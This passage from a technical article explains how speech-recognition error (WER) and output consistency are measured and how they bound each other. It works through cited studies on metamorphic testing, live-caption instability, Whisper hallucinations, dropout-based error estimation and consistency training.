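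The tester also chooses whether to count words or characters. In characters, *off* and *of* differ by one edit, and *nine* and *night* by three. The mean disagreement of P and R is 11.9% of the 28 characters in the reference (including spaces), much lower than the 33.3% for words, because the wrong words resemble the right ones. The choice can also affect rankings. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) ran four recognisers on clean LibriSpeech recordings and found that their ranking by WER differed from their ranking by character error rate. Chinese has no spaces between words, so *X-AuT* counts characters for Chinese and words for English.

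### Spelling and punctuation

Consistent habits of style, such as always writing *Mr* for *mister*, can raise WER but don't make a recogniser's transcripts disagree with one another. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) scored recognisers against several references written in opposing styles and concluded that published WERs probably overstate the number of real errors significantly.

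If a recogniser's formatting is inconsistent, however, its transcripts can differ even when the words are the same. For example, it might write *nine* on one draw and *9* on the next. The change rate is especially sensitive to this, because a difference of one comma counts as a change.

Standardising the transcripts, as testers do before calculating WER, removes many of these differences. *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?* (Lau, Tan and colleagues, 2023) changes case and punctuation, expands abbreviations such as *Mr* and writes numerals as words. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) also expands contractions, so that *don't* and *do not* match. For Mandarin, *X-AuT* counts words that sound alike but use different characters as a separate kind of agreement.

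How much to standardise the transcripts before comparing them depends on who or what reads them. A person will hardly care whether a transcript has *9* or *nine*. A program that looks for a digit to set a timer may work with *9* and fail with *nine*, and standardising the text would hide that difference.

### Distance in meaning

Edit distance treats *nine* and *night* like any other pair of different words. To measure how much the meaning changes, a tester can use a language model that turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. With $e(h)$ for the embedding of transcript $h$, a common distance between two transcripts is

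$$d(h_i, h_j) = 1 - \frac{e(h_i) \cdot e(h_j)}{\lVert e(h_i) \rVert \, \lVert e(h_j) \rVert}$$

The distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction. Its average over all pairs measures how consistent the transcripts are in meaning. *Read What You Hear* (2026) lists a measure of this kind, Semantic Distance, as an alternative to WER for scoring a transcript against a reference. *Lost in Transcription* (2024), on stuttering and other disfluent speech, uses BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual words in context. Both measures can also compare two outputs, since neither needs one of the texts to be correct.

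These distances are harder to interpret than a count of words. A value of 0.4 can only be interpreted relative to the model that produced it, and the model may place *turn the heating on* close to *turn the heating off* because both are about heating.

Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) show in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* how much the choice of metric can matter. Their method, GATAS, adjusts the sounds of a sentence inside a text-to-speech model, searching for a version that still sounds natural but that a recogniser transcribes differently. They tested it on Whisper tiny with 100 short English sentences, and set the recogniser to always return its most likely output so that identical audio would give identical text.

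The GATAS paper compares its method with three others. The waveform method uses the same search but mixes noise directly into the audio. SMACK alters features such as rhythm and intonation. PGD has full access to the recogniser's internals. A test counts as successful if the transcript changes at all. Ten people also rated the sound quality of ten clips from each method on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Transcripts changed | Character distance | Embedding distance | Sound quality |
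|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATAS | 98% | 0.047 | 0.439 | 4.81 |
| Waveform | 99% | 0.695 | 0.908 | 1.24 |
| SMACK | 100% | 0.191 | 0.806 | 1.31 |
| PGD | 100% | 0.157 | 0.870 | 3.73 |

The four methods change almost the same share of transcripts, but the waveform method changes the output about fifteen times as much as GATAS when measured by character distance. SMACK changes more characters than PGD, but PGD moves the embedding further.

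Wilbrand Peña and colleagues point out that a changed transcript is not in itself an error, which is why they report the other measures. The listeners' ratings support their point. The waveform method produces audio so poor that a different transcript is hardly a fault, while GATAS's audio is almost as good as the unaltered synthetic speech, which scored 4.92. Whisper transcribed one GATAS clip of *A pound of sugar costs more than eggs* as *A town of Shubber costs more than eggs*.

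GATAS tried about 5,000 versions of each sentence on average, searching for one that changed the transcript, so the 98% is also not the probability that a random disturbance would change it. A recogniser could be stable under almost all random noise and still have a change rate near 100% in a search like this.

To guide the search, GATAS uses a simpler measure of meaning, the share of the original content words that survive in the transcript:

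$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|W(\text{original}) \cap W(\text{output})|}{|W(\text{original})|}$$

$W$ is the set of words left after removing common function words such as *the* and *on* and reducing the others to their basic forms. For the heating command, these are *turn*, *heat* and *nine*. P's first and third transcripts each keep two of the three. Its second keeps all three, as it should, because writing *of* for *off* is harmless. But standard lists of function words also include *off* and *not*, so *turn the heating on* would have a perfect overlap with *turn the heating off*. Invented words don't lower the overlap, because it counts only words from the original. SITAR's tiers depend on whether an error changes the outcome, so they would handle these cases better if a tester applied them to pairs of outputs.

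### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers often need to test a program without knowing the correct output for every input. Metamorphic testing lets them do this by checking a relation between outputs. Asyrofi, Yang and Lo (2021) explain in *CrossASR++* that testing a recogniser this way assumes a subtle disturbance of the audio should not change the transcript. Any change counts as a fault, so the tester needs no reference transcript. A recogniser that writes *eating* for every version of a recording therefore passes, whether or not the speaker said *eating*.

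Ji, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *ASRTest*, apply this idea with three families of alterations, which change characteristics of the speech, add noise or simulate reverberation. They tested four recognisers on four datasets. Retraining on the altered recordings improved recognition by 19.1% on average.

*SR-MT* tested commercial services from iFLYTEK, Baidu and Google and ranked their robustness on five levels. On average, the services failed to recognise 13.5% of words correctly at an SNR of 10 dB. Although the paper uses a metamorphic method, this figure measures accuracy, not consistency, because it counts words as right or wrong.

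These tests assume that altering the audio should not change the transcript, which holds only if people can still understand the altered audio. *AequeVox* (2021) simulates different environments to compare how well recognisers serve different groups of speakers, and therefore also checks whether people can understand its simulations. Without such a check, a tester may blame a recogniser for changing its transcript of speech that nobody could understand.

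Differential testing compares the outputs of different recognisers for the same audio. In CrossASR++, a text-to-speech program converts a sentence to speech and several recognisers transcribe it. If the recogniser under test reproduces the sentence, the test passes. If it transcribes the sentence incorrectly but at least one other recogniser transcribes it correctly, the test fails. If they all make mistakes, the result is indeterminable, because the synthetic speech may be at fault.

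The heating command shows a weakness in this rule. On draws 1 and 2, P and Q fail because R is right. On draw 3 all three are wrong, so the result is indeterminable. R therefore never fails, even though it produced the worst transcript of all.

The number of failures also depends on which other recognisers take part. Asyrofi and colleagues ran the tool for five hours, drawing on 20,000 sentences from the European Parliament. With four recognisers, it found 319 failures for DeepSpeech. Adding wav2vec 2.0 raised this to 399, although DeepSpeech hadn't changed. The extra recogniser got some sentences right that all the others had got wrong, which turned indeterminable results into failures. The count is therefore useful for finding faults to fix, but not as a robustness score.

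Synthetic speech can also cause false alarms, in which the recogniser mistranscribes the synthetic voice but transcribes a human one correctly. Lau and colleagues checked the failures found with synthetic speech against recordings of people reading the same sentences, and between 13% and 34% were false alarms, depending on the recogniser. The rate also varied with the voice, at 17% for Google's text-to-speech program and 32% for Espeak. A tester who measures consistency on synthetic voices may therefore be partly measuring the quality of the voices.

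### Agreement and correctness in multiple-choice tests

Some newer models take a recording and a written question and choose an answer from a list. López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025), in *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, tested whether four of these models give the same answer when the wording of the question or the order of the options changes. They left the audio unchanged, so their results measure sensitivity to text, not sound, but their two metrics are easy to compare with those for transcripts.

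The consistency rate is the share of pairs of answers that agree. With $r_{ij}$ for the answer to question $i$ in version $j$, $n$ questions and $m$ versions of each,

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{j<k} [\,r_{ij} = r_{ik}\,]$$

This is one minus the share of pairs that differ. The correctness rate is stricter, because a question counts only if the model answers it correctly in every version:

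$$\mathrm{CoR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{j=1}^{m} [\,r_{ij} \text{ is correct}\,]$$

On MMAU, a set of 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds, López and colleagues put the four options in all 24 possible orders:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Consistency rate | Correctness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 72.8% | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.1% | 0.76 | 0.49 |
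| Kimi-Audio-7B | 63.8% | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 58.9% | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Kimi-Audio is more accurate than Audio Flamingo 2 but less consistent, and there are fewer questions that it answers correctly in every order. Someone who needs dependable answers might reasonably prefer Audio Flamingo 2.

The correctness rate falls as the number of versions grows, since each version is another chance to fail. Kimi-Audio's rate is 0.33 over 24 orders and 0.58 over seven wordings of the question. Part of that gap may come from testing more orders than wordings, so the figures don't show that the model is more sensitive to order than to wording.

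If a whole transcript counts as one answer, the consistency rate is 0 for P, 1 for Q and 0.33 for R, and the correctness rate is 0 for all three. The correctness rate is too strict for most transcripts, because one wrong word in any version reduces that sentence's score to zero. A less strict equivalent is the highest WER over the draws, which is 16.7% for P and Q and 50% for R.

A model that picks at random from four options also agrees with itself by chance a quarter of the time, whereas two random transcripts would almost never match. López and colleagues don't report a consistency rate when they reword the options, because two answers with the same meaning then no longer have the same text. Transcripts routinely have this problem, as when one contains *nine* and another *9*.

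### Revisions in live transcription

Live captioning shows partial transcripts while the speaker is still talking, and the recogniser often revises words it has already shown. Each partial transcript covers the same audio as the one before plus a little more, so the transcripts are ordered, like the frames of ImageNet-P. A tester can compare consecutive transcripts without adding any noise.

Shangguan, Knister and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Quality and Stability of a Streaming End-to-End On-Device Speech Recognizer*, define two metrics for this:

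$$\mathrm{UPWR} = \frac{\text{unstable words in all partial results}}{\text{words in all final transcripts}}, \qquad \mathrm{UPSR} = \frac{\text{revised partial results}}{\text{utterances}}$$

The unstable partial word ratio (UPWR) divides the number of unstable words by the number of words in the final transcript, and the unstable partial segment ratio (UPSR) uses the number of revisions instead. In one example, someone dictates *here comma lived a man who sailed to sea*. The recogniser first writes *Here come*, then *Here comma*, then replaces the word *comma* with the punctuation mark. Later *Lived* becomes *lived*, *two seeds* becomes *2 seeds*, and *sell 2 seeds* becomes *sailed to sea*. These changes add up to 11 unstable words and five revisions. The final transcript has nine words if the comma counts as one, so the UPWR is 11/9, or 1.22. The UPSR is 5.

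When a recogniser revises a word in a partial result, every later word also counts as unstable. If *Lived a man who* becomes *lived a man who*, the count of unstable words rises by four, although the edit distance is one. A revision near the start of a partial result therefore adds more to the count than one near the end. This may suit captions, where a reader has to find their place again after a revision.

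Shangguan and colleagues then changed the training data of a recogniser and the interval at which it shows new results:

| Training data | Interval | WER (%) | UPWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 50 ms | 4.3 | 0.21 |
| Several sources | 50 ms | 4.0 | 0.37 |
| Several sources, uniform formatting | 50 ms | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| The same, with each source labelled | 50 ms | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| The same, with each source labelled | 200 ms | 3.6 | 0.04 |

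Adding more sources lowered the WER but increased instability by about three quarters. The sources followed different conventions for capitals and punctuation, and the recogniser switched between them. For the model with uniform formatting, formatting changes still accounted for 47.6% of all instability, and about half of those were changes in capitalisation. Standardising the text before comparison would remove these changes from the score, but people watching the captions would still see them.

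Showing results every 200 milliseconds instead of every 50 cut the UPWR by about 72%, but words appeared 75 milliseconds later on average. Some revisions are unavoidable without such a delay. A recogniser that has received only part of *my opinion* may reasonably write *my open*, and correcting it is better than keeping it. In ImageNet-P, by contrast, the picture contains the same object throughout, so there is no similar reason for the label to change.

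Some systems replace the live text with a more careful transcript when the speaker finishes. *Partial Rewriting for Multi-Stage ASR* (2023) therefore calculates the UPWR separately for the partial results, for the step from the last partial result to the final transcript, and for the whole sequence. A single figure for the whole sequence would not show whether the captions flickered during a sentence or stayed mostly stable and then changed substantially at the end.

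## How error and consistency limit each other, and where they part

Word error rate (WER) and pairwise disagreement are both based on edit distance, so a tester who knows one can work out limits on the other.

### Two limits on a pair of transcripts

Error and consistency limit each other because edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one text into another, obeys the triangle inequality. The distance from text $a$ to text $c$ is never more than the distance from $a$ to $b$ plus the distance from $b$ to $c$. For example, if five edits turn $a$ into $b$ and three more turn $b$ into $c$, those eight edits turn $a$ into $c$, so the distance from $a$ to $c$ is at most eight. The distance is also the same in both directions, because every edit can be undone with a single edit.

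Let $r$ be the reference, and let $h_i$ and $h_j$ be a recogniser's outputs for two noisy versions of the same recording. Going from one output to the other by way of the reference gives

$$\mathrm{ED}(h_i, h_j) \le \mathrm{ED}(h_i, r) + \mathrm{ED}(h_j, r)$$

Two outputs therefore can't differ by more than the sum of their errors. Going from $h_i$ to the reference by way of $h_j$ gives $\mathrm{ED}(h_i, r) \le \mathrm{ED}(h_i, h_j) + \mathrm{ED}(h_j, r)$. The same holds with $i$ and $j$ swapped, so

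$$\big|\,\mathrm{ED}(h_i, r) - \mathrm{ED}(h_j, r)\,\big| \le \mathrm{ED}(h_i, h_j)$$

The error counts of two outputs can't differ by more than the outputs themselves do.

### Averages over repeated noise

Now divide every distance by the number of words in the reference. Let $e_i$ be the WER on draw $i$, $d_{ij}$ the disagreement between draws $i$ and $j$, and $m$ the number of draws. Averaging the first inequality over all pairs gives

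$$\bar{e} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{d}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the mean WER and $\bar{d}$ the mean pairwise disagreement. The half appears because each pair contains two draws and every draw is in equally many pairs, so the average of $e_i + e_j$ over the pairs is $2\bar{e}$.

The second inequality limits the variance of the WER:

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = \frac{1}{2m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} (e_i - e_j)^2 \le \frac{1}{2m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} d_{ij}^{\,2}$$

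The equality follows from multiplying out the square. The average of $(e_i - e_j)^2$ over all ordered pairs, including each draw paired with itself, is twice the mean of $e^2$ minus twice $\bar{e}^2$, which is twice the variance. If the tester divides by $m-1$ instead of $m$ when calculating the variance, the same inequality holds with the self-pairs left out of the average.

For the three recognisers of the heating command, the figures are:

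| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean WER | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Half the mean disagreement | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Variance of WER | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Half the mean squared disagreement | 0.037 | 0 | 0.056 |

The first limit is exact for P and R, where each recogniser's disagreement alone implies a mean WER of at least 16.7%. For Q the limit is zero, which is uninformative because no recogniser can have a mean WER below zero. The second limit is exact for R. Four of R's nine ordered pairs have a disagreement of 50% and the others have none, so half the mean squared disagreement is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.25 / 9$, or 0.056. P's variance is zero, although its disagreement would allow a higher value.

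A tester who has no reference doesn't know the reference's length, but can still calculate a lower bound on WER. The reference can't be longer than an output's word count plus its number of errors. If the outputs average $L$ words and differ by $D$ edits on average, the mean WER is therefore at least $D/(2L + D)$. For P this is 2/14, or 14.3%, slightly below the true WER of 16.7%.

The same reasoning applies to image classifiers. If two labels for the same picture differ, at least one is wrong, so the share of pairs that differ is at most twice the error rate. In 31-frame sequences where the scale of the picture changed, ResNet-18 gave different labels to 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames, so it must have mislabelled at least 7.5% of frames. The true figure is probably far higher, since ResNet-18 mislabels 30.2% of unaltered photographs.

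With only two classes, each picture has only one possible wrong label, so the variance limit is always exact. With a thousand classes, or with transcripts, two outputs can be wrong in different ways, so the limit may not be exact.

A recogniser's mean disagreement can be at most twice its mean WER, so low error guarantees consistency. With a mean WER of 2%, mean disagreement can't exceed 4%. With a mean WER of 40%, the limit is 80%, which hardly restricts anything. Even perfect consistency doesn't guarantee low error, because a recogniser that transcribed every recording as *thank you* would have zero disagreement.

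Disagreement also doesn't identify which transcript is wrong, though a vote can help. Taking the most common word at each position of P's three transcripts gives *turn the heating off at nine*, which is correct even though none of the three is. The same method doesn't help with Q, where the vote returns *eating*. *Finding consensus in speech recognition* applies a similar idea inside a recogniser, adding up the probabilities of all candidate sentences that share a word and choosing the text with the fewest expected word errors.

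### Invented text

Speech recognisers sometimes hallucinate, writing fluent text unrelated to the audio. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for hallucinations by transcribing the same audio twice. They ran 13,140 recordings, each about one sentence long, through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023, without adding noise. The recordings came from interviews with people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and a control group. Where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the reference, the researchers checked for invented text by hand.

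Across two runs, invented text appeared in 312 transcripts of 187 recordings, so 125 recordings had it in both runs and 62 in only one. In 38% of those transcripts the invented text was harmful, for example because it described violence or gave someone a made-up illness.

One speaker said *pick the bread and peanut butter*. Both transcripts begin *Take the bread and add butter*. The first continues *In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter*, and the second *Take 2 or 3 sticks, dip them both in the mixed egg wash and coat*. The transcripts have 11 and 17 errors against the six-word reference and differ from each other by 14 edits.

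A tester could tell from that difference alone that the transcripts average at least seven errors, which is half the true average of 14. Comparing the transcripts reveals the invented recipes but not *take* for *pick* or *add* for *peanut*, because both transcripts contain those errors.

Koenecke and colleagues note that their count is probably too low, because they would have missed any invented text that was identical in both runs. But the runs were up to a month apart, so changes to the service may have caused some of the differences. When they retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after an update, only 12 still produced invented text.

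Some invented text repeats across recordings. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech, with the randomness in its output turned off. It wrote text for 40.3% of them. *Thank you* made up 25% of these outputs and *thanks for watching* another 10%, probably because Whisper learned from video subtitles. If Whisper drew its text at random from these outputs, two recordings would get identical text about 8% of the time.

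The phrase a particular sound produces is less predictable. Barański and colleagues cut or repeated 200 of the sounds to make versions lasting 1, 10, 20 and 30 seconds. Among the versions that produced text, 18% to 31% gave the same text as the original sound, depending on the length. Changing the length would therefore expose most of the invented phrases, but a sizeable minority would look stable.

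Ordinary WER can't score recordings without speech, because the reference has no words and the formula would divide by zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) instead counts how often Whisper outputs any text for them. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a change to Whisper that removes over 80% of the text invented for non-speech audio without reducing accuracy on speech. A tester who measured only WER on speech would have missed this improvement.

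Recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also invent text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers, including three from Nvidia, on 57,390 segments of company earnings calls. They calculated the WER between every pair of outputs and picked out segments with high disagreement. Annotators listened to 3,611 of these segments and found invented text from every recogniser, in 21% to 44% of its transcripts of them. Koenecke and colleagues had concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, because they found no comparable inventions when they ran the 187 recordings through five other companies' services. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them.

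These rates apply only to segments on which the recognisers disagreed, so they are not estimates for ordinary calls. The method would also tend to miss inventions that the recognisers share, and all seven invented thirteen of the same words and phrases, including *okay*, *thank you* and *you know*. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper were trained on Whisper's transcripts, so they may make the same errors. Agreement between such models is weak evidence that a transcript is right.

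A low WER doesn't reliably indicate that a transcript is free of invented text. Some transcripts in HALAS contained invented text with a WER of only 6.25%, or one error in sixteen words. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), which adds random noise to recordings to find models prone to invention, likewise argues that WER doesn't separate invented text from misheard words. An incorrect *okay* counts the same in WER whether the recogniser misheard a word or made it up.

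### Estimating errors without a reference

Half the disagreement is a guaranteed minimum for the error, but testers often want an estimate. In *Analyzing Uncertainties in Speech Recognition Using Dropout*, Vyas, Dighe and colleagues (2019) estimated WER by disturbing the recogniser instead of the audio. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a neural network, normally only during training. If it is left on afterwards, the recogniser gives varying outputs for the same recording. Their estimate was the average number of edits between these outputs and the output with dropout off, divided by the average output length.

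The estimates were close on telephone conversations. One recogniser had a true WER of 23.3% and an estimated WER of 22.7%, and another had a true WER of 24.0% and an estimated WER of 25.2%. For the second recogniser, the correlation between estimated and true WER on single utterances was 0.75.

The triangle inequality doesn't guarantee this result, and an example from Vyas and colleagues shows how errors in the estimate can cancel. The speaker said *i say agree with you a hundred percent there*. The standard output was *i i agree with the a hundred percent there or*, which has three errors. Four outputs with dropout differed from it as follows:

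- Two correctly changed *the* to *you*.
- Three correctly left out *or*.
- Two wrongly changed the first *i* to *yes*.
- All four kept the second *i*, which should have been *say*.

That makes seven edits over four outputs, an average of 1.75, compared with three real errors. The estimate leaves out the repeated *i* but includes the new error *yes*. An estimate matches the true WER over a whole test set only if the new errors that dropout introduces balance the old ones it leaves in place, and this isn't guaranteed for a different recogniser or kind of speech.

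Khurana, Moritz and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Driven Self-Training*, used dropout to choose training data. They trained a recogniser on people reading news aloud and then had it transcribe 100,000 recordings from TED talks. They wanted to train it further on its own transcripts, but only on the reliable ones. *On Unsupervised Uncertainty-Driven Speech Pseudo-Label Filtering and Model Calibration* (2022) writes their test as

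$$u = \max_{t} \frac{\mathrm{ED}(h_0, h_t)}{|h_0|}$$

where $h_0$ is the standard output and each $h_t$ is an output with dropout. Khurana and colleagues used three dropout outputs per recording and kept the standard transcript if $u$ was below a threshold. They don't specify whether the distance counts words or characters, so the threshold may not be on the same scale as WER. The last column below shows the WER on a separate set of talks after training, which was 35.0% before it.

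| Threshold | Transcripts kept | WER of those kept (%) | WER after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7,000 | 14.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.3 | 38,000 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| 0.5 | 70,000 | 34.0 | 27.6 |
| 0.7 | 90,000 | 39.0 | 27.9 |
| None | 100,000 | 42.0 | 27.7 |

Consistent transcripts were much more accurate than the rest. But even the most consistent 7% had a WER of 14.0%, because the recogniser repeated many of its errors with dropout on. The strictest threshold produced the worst recogniser, probably because it left so little training data.

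Khurana and colleagues then repeated the process five times on the full set of 265,000 recordings, with a threshold of 0.3. The number of transcripts that passed rose from 100,000 to 230,000, and the WER on the separate talks fell to 21.1%. But the WER of the transcripts that passed stayed at about 25% in every round. As the recogniser improved, it became consistent on more of the recordings, including ones it still got wrong.

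Another approach is to learn from labelled examples how disagreement relates to error. *Word Error Rate Estimation Without ASR Output* (2020) describes an earlier system, e-WER, which predicted the number of errors and the number of words in the reference from the outputs of two different recognisers and internal signals from one of them. Dividing the predicted number of errors by the predicted number of words gives an estimated WER. Such a system can correct for a typical share of repeated errors, but only if the new recordings resemble the examples.

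To detect a repeated error in a transcript, the tester needs information beyond the recogniser's own outputs. *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* combines agreement with another recogniser and a measure of how well the text matches the speech. *Read What You Hear* also scores transcripts against the audio, partly because recognisers' own confidence scores tend to be too high. If every transcript has *eating* where the speaker said *heating*, comparing the text with the recording can reveal the missing *h*.

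Disagreement between outputs can also help detect manipulated audio. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, run a recogniser at several numerical precisions and treat a high average WER between its outputs as a sign that someone may have tampered with the input.

### Errors that repeat

Different repeated errors need different measures to expose them:

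| Repeated error | Measure that exposes it |
|---|---|
| *eating* for *heating* under every draw of noise | WER against a reference |
| *thanks for watching* on recordings without speech | Share of such recordings that produce any text |
| A customer's name, always misspelt | Error rate on names alone |
| A vowel of one accent, always misheard | Separate WER for speakers with that accent |
| A mistake copied from the reference | WER against a corrected reference |

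Overall WER includes the errors on names and accents but can make them look negligible. If a name makes up one word in 500, misspelling it every time adds only 0.2 points. If 5% of speakers have a particular accent and their WER is 10 points higher than everyone else's, that adds 0.5 points.

Copied mistakes are worse, because they lower WER. The triangle inequality gives some protection if the tester knows how inaccurate the reference is. Let $r$ be what the speaker really said and $r'$ the faulty reference. Then

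$$\mathrm{ED}(h, r) \ge \mathrm{ED}(r, r') - \mathrm{ED}(h, r')$$

Lebryk and colleagues flagged 3% of the reference words in VoxPopuli. If all of these are real errors, a recogniser with a WER of 2% against the official references must have a true WER of at least about 1%.

Lebryk and colleagues relied on agreement between four recognisers to find these errors. This method works only if the four don't make the same mistakes. They reduced the risk of shared mistakes by choosing recognisers that transcribe the sounds of speech accurately and by counting only corrections that the audio supports.

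A repeated error, once found, can be easier to fix than a variable one. In their study of non-speech audio, Barański and colleagues listed phrases that Whisper often invents, leaving out those that people often say, such as *thank you*. They then added other sounds before or after speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly, which raised its WER to 104.8%. Deleting the listed phrases and any repeated loops of text reduced this to 17.1%, but a list can't remove invented text that changes with every run.

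### Training for consistency

Low error forces consistency, but the inequalities don't guarantee that training a recogniser to be consistent will make it more accurate. Stability training made an image classifier less accurate on corrupted pictures. In speech, Yao, Kang and colleagues (2024) clearly improved accuracy with consistency training in *CR-CTC*.

Their recognisers use a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each short slice of audio, the network assigns probabilities to pieces of words and to a blank, which stands for no new text. During training, Yao and colleagues make two copies of each recording and hide different random parts of each. With $z^{(a)}$ and $z^{(b)}$ for the network's probabilities on the two copies and $y$ for the reference, the quantity that training minimises is

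$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTC}}(z^{(a)}, y) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTC}}(z^{(b)}, y)\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CR}}(z^{(a)}, z^{(b)})$$

The first part penalises errors against the reference. The second penalises differences between the two sets of probabilities, slice by slice, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.2.

The added penalty lowered the WER of a recogniser with 64 million parameters from 2.52% to 2.10% on the cleaner part of LibriSpeech and from 6.02% to 4.61% on the harder part. On GigaSpeech, which is larger and more varied, the WER fell from 11.27% to 10.72%.

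Much of this improvement seems to have little to do with robustness to altered audio. When both copies had the same parts of the audio hidden, and no more than in ordinary training, they differed only in which parts of the network were randomly switched off. The WER on the harder part of LibriSpeech still fell to 5.11%, about two thirds of the full improvement. A separate method that discouraged overconfident probabilities, without comparing copies, reached 5.22%.

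A lower WER also doesn't show how much more stable the transcripts became. To find out, a tester would measure the pairwise disagreement among each recogniser's transcripts under fresh noise, and check whether it fell by more than the WER did from one recogniser to the other.

This training depends on the reference transcript, because a network that gave the same probabilities for every recording would have no consistency penalty. Only the penalty for errors against the reference rules this out. Yao and colleagues saw a possible hint of this problem when they removed a safeguard that treats each copy's output as a fixed target for the other. WER on the harder part of LibriSpeech rose from 4.62% to 4.97%, and they suspect the network was drifting towards a solution that ignores which parts of the audio are hidden.
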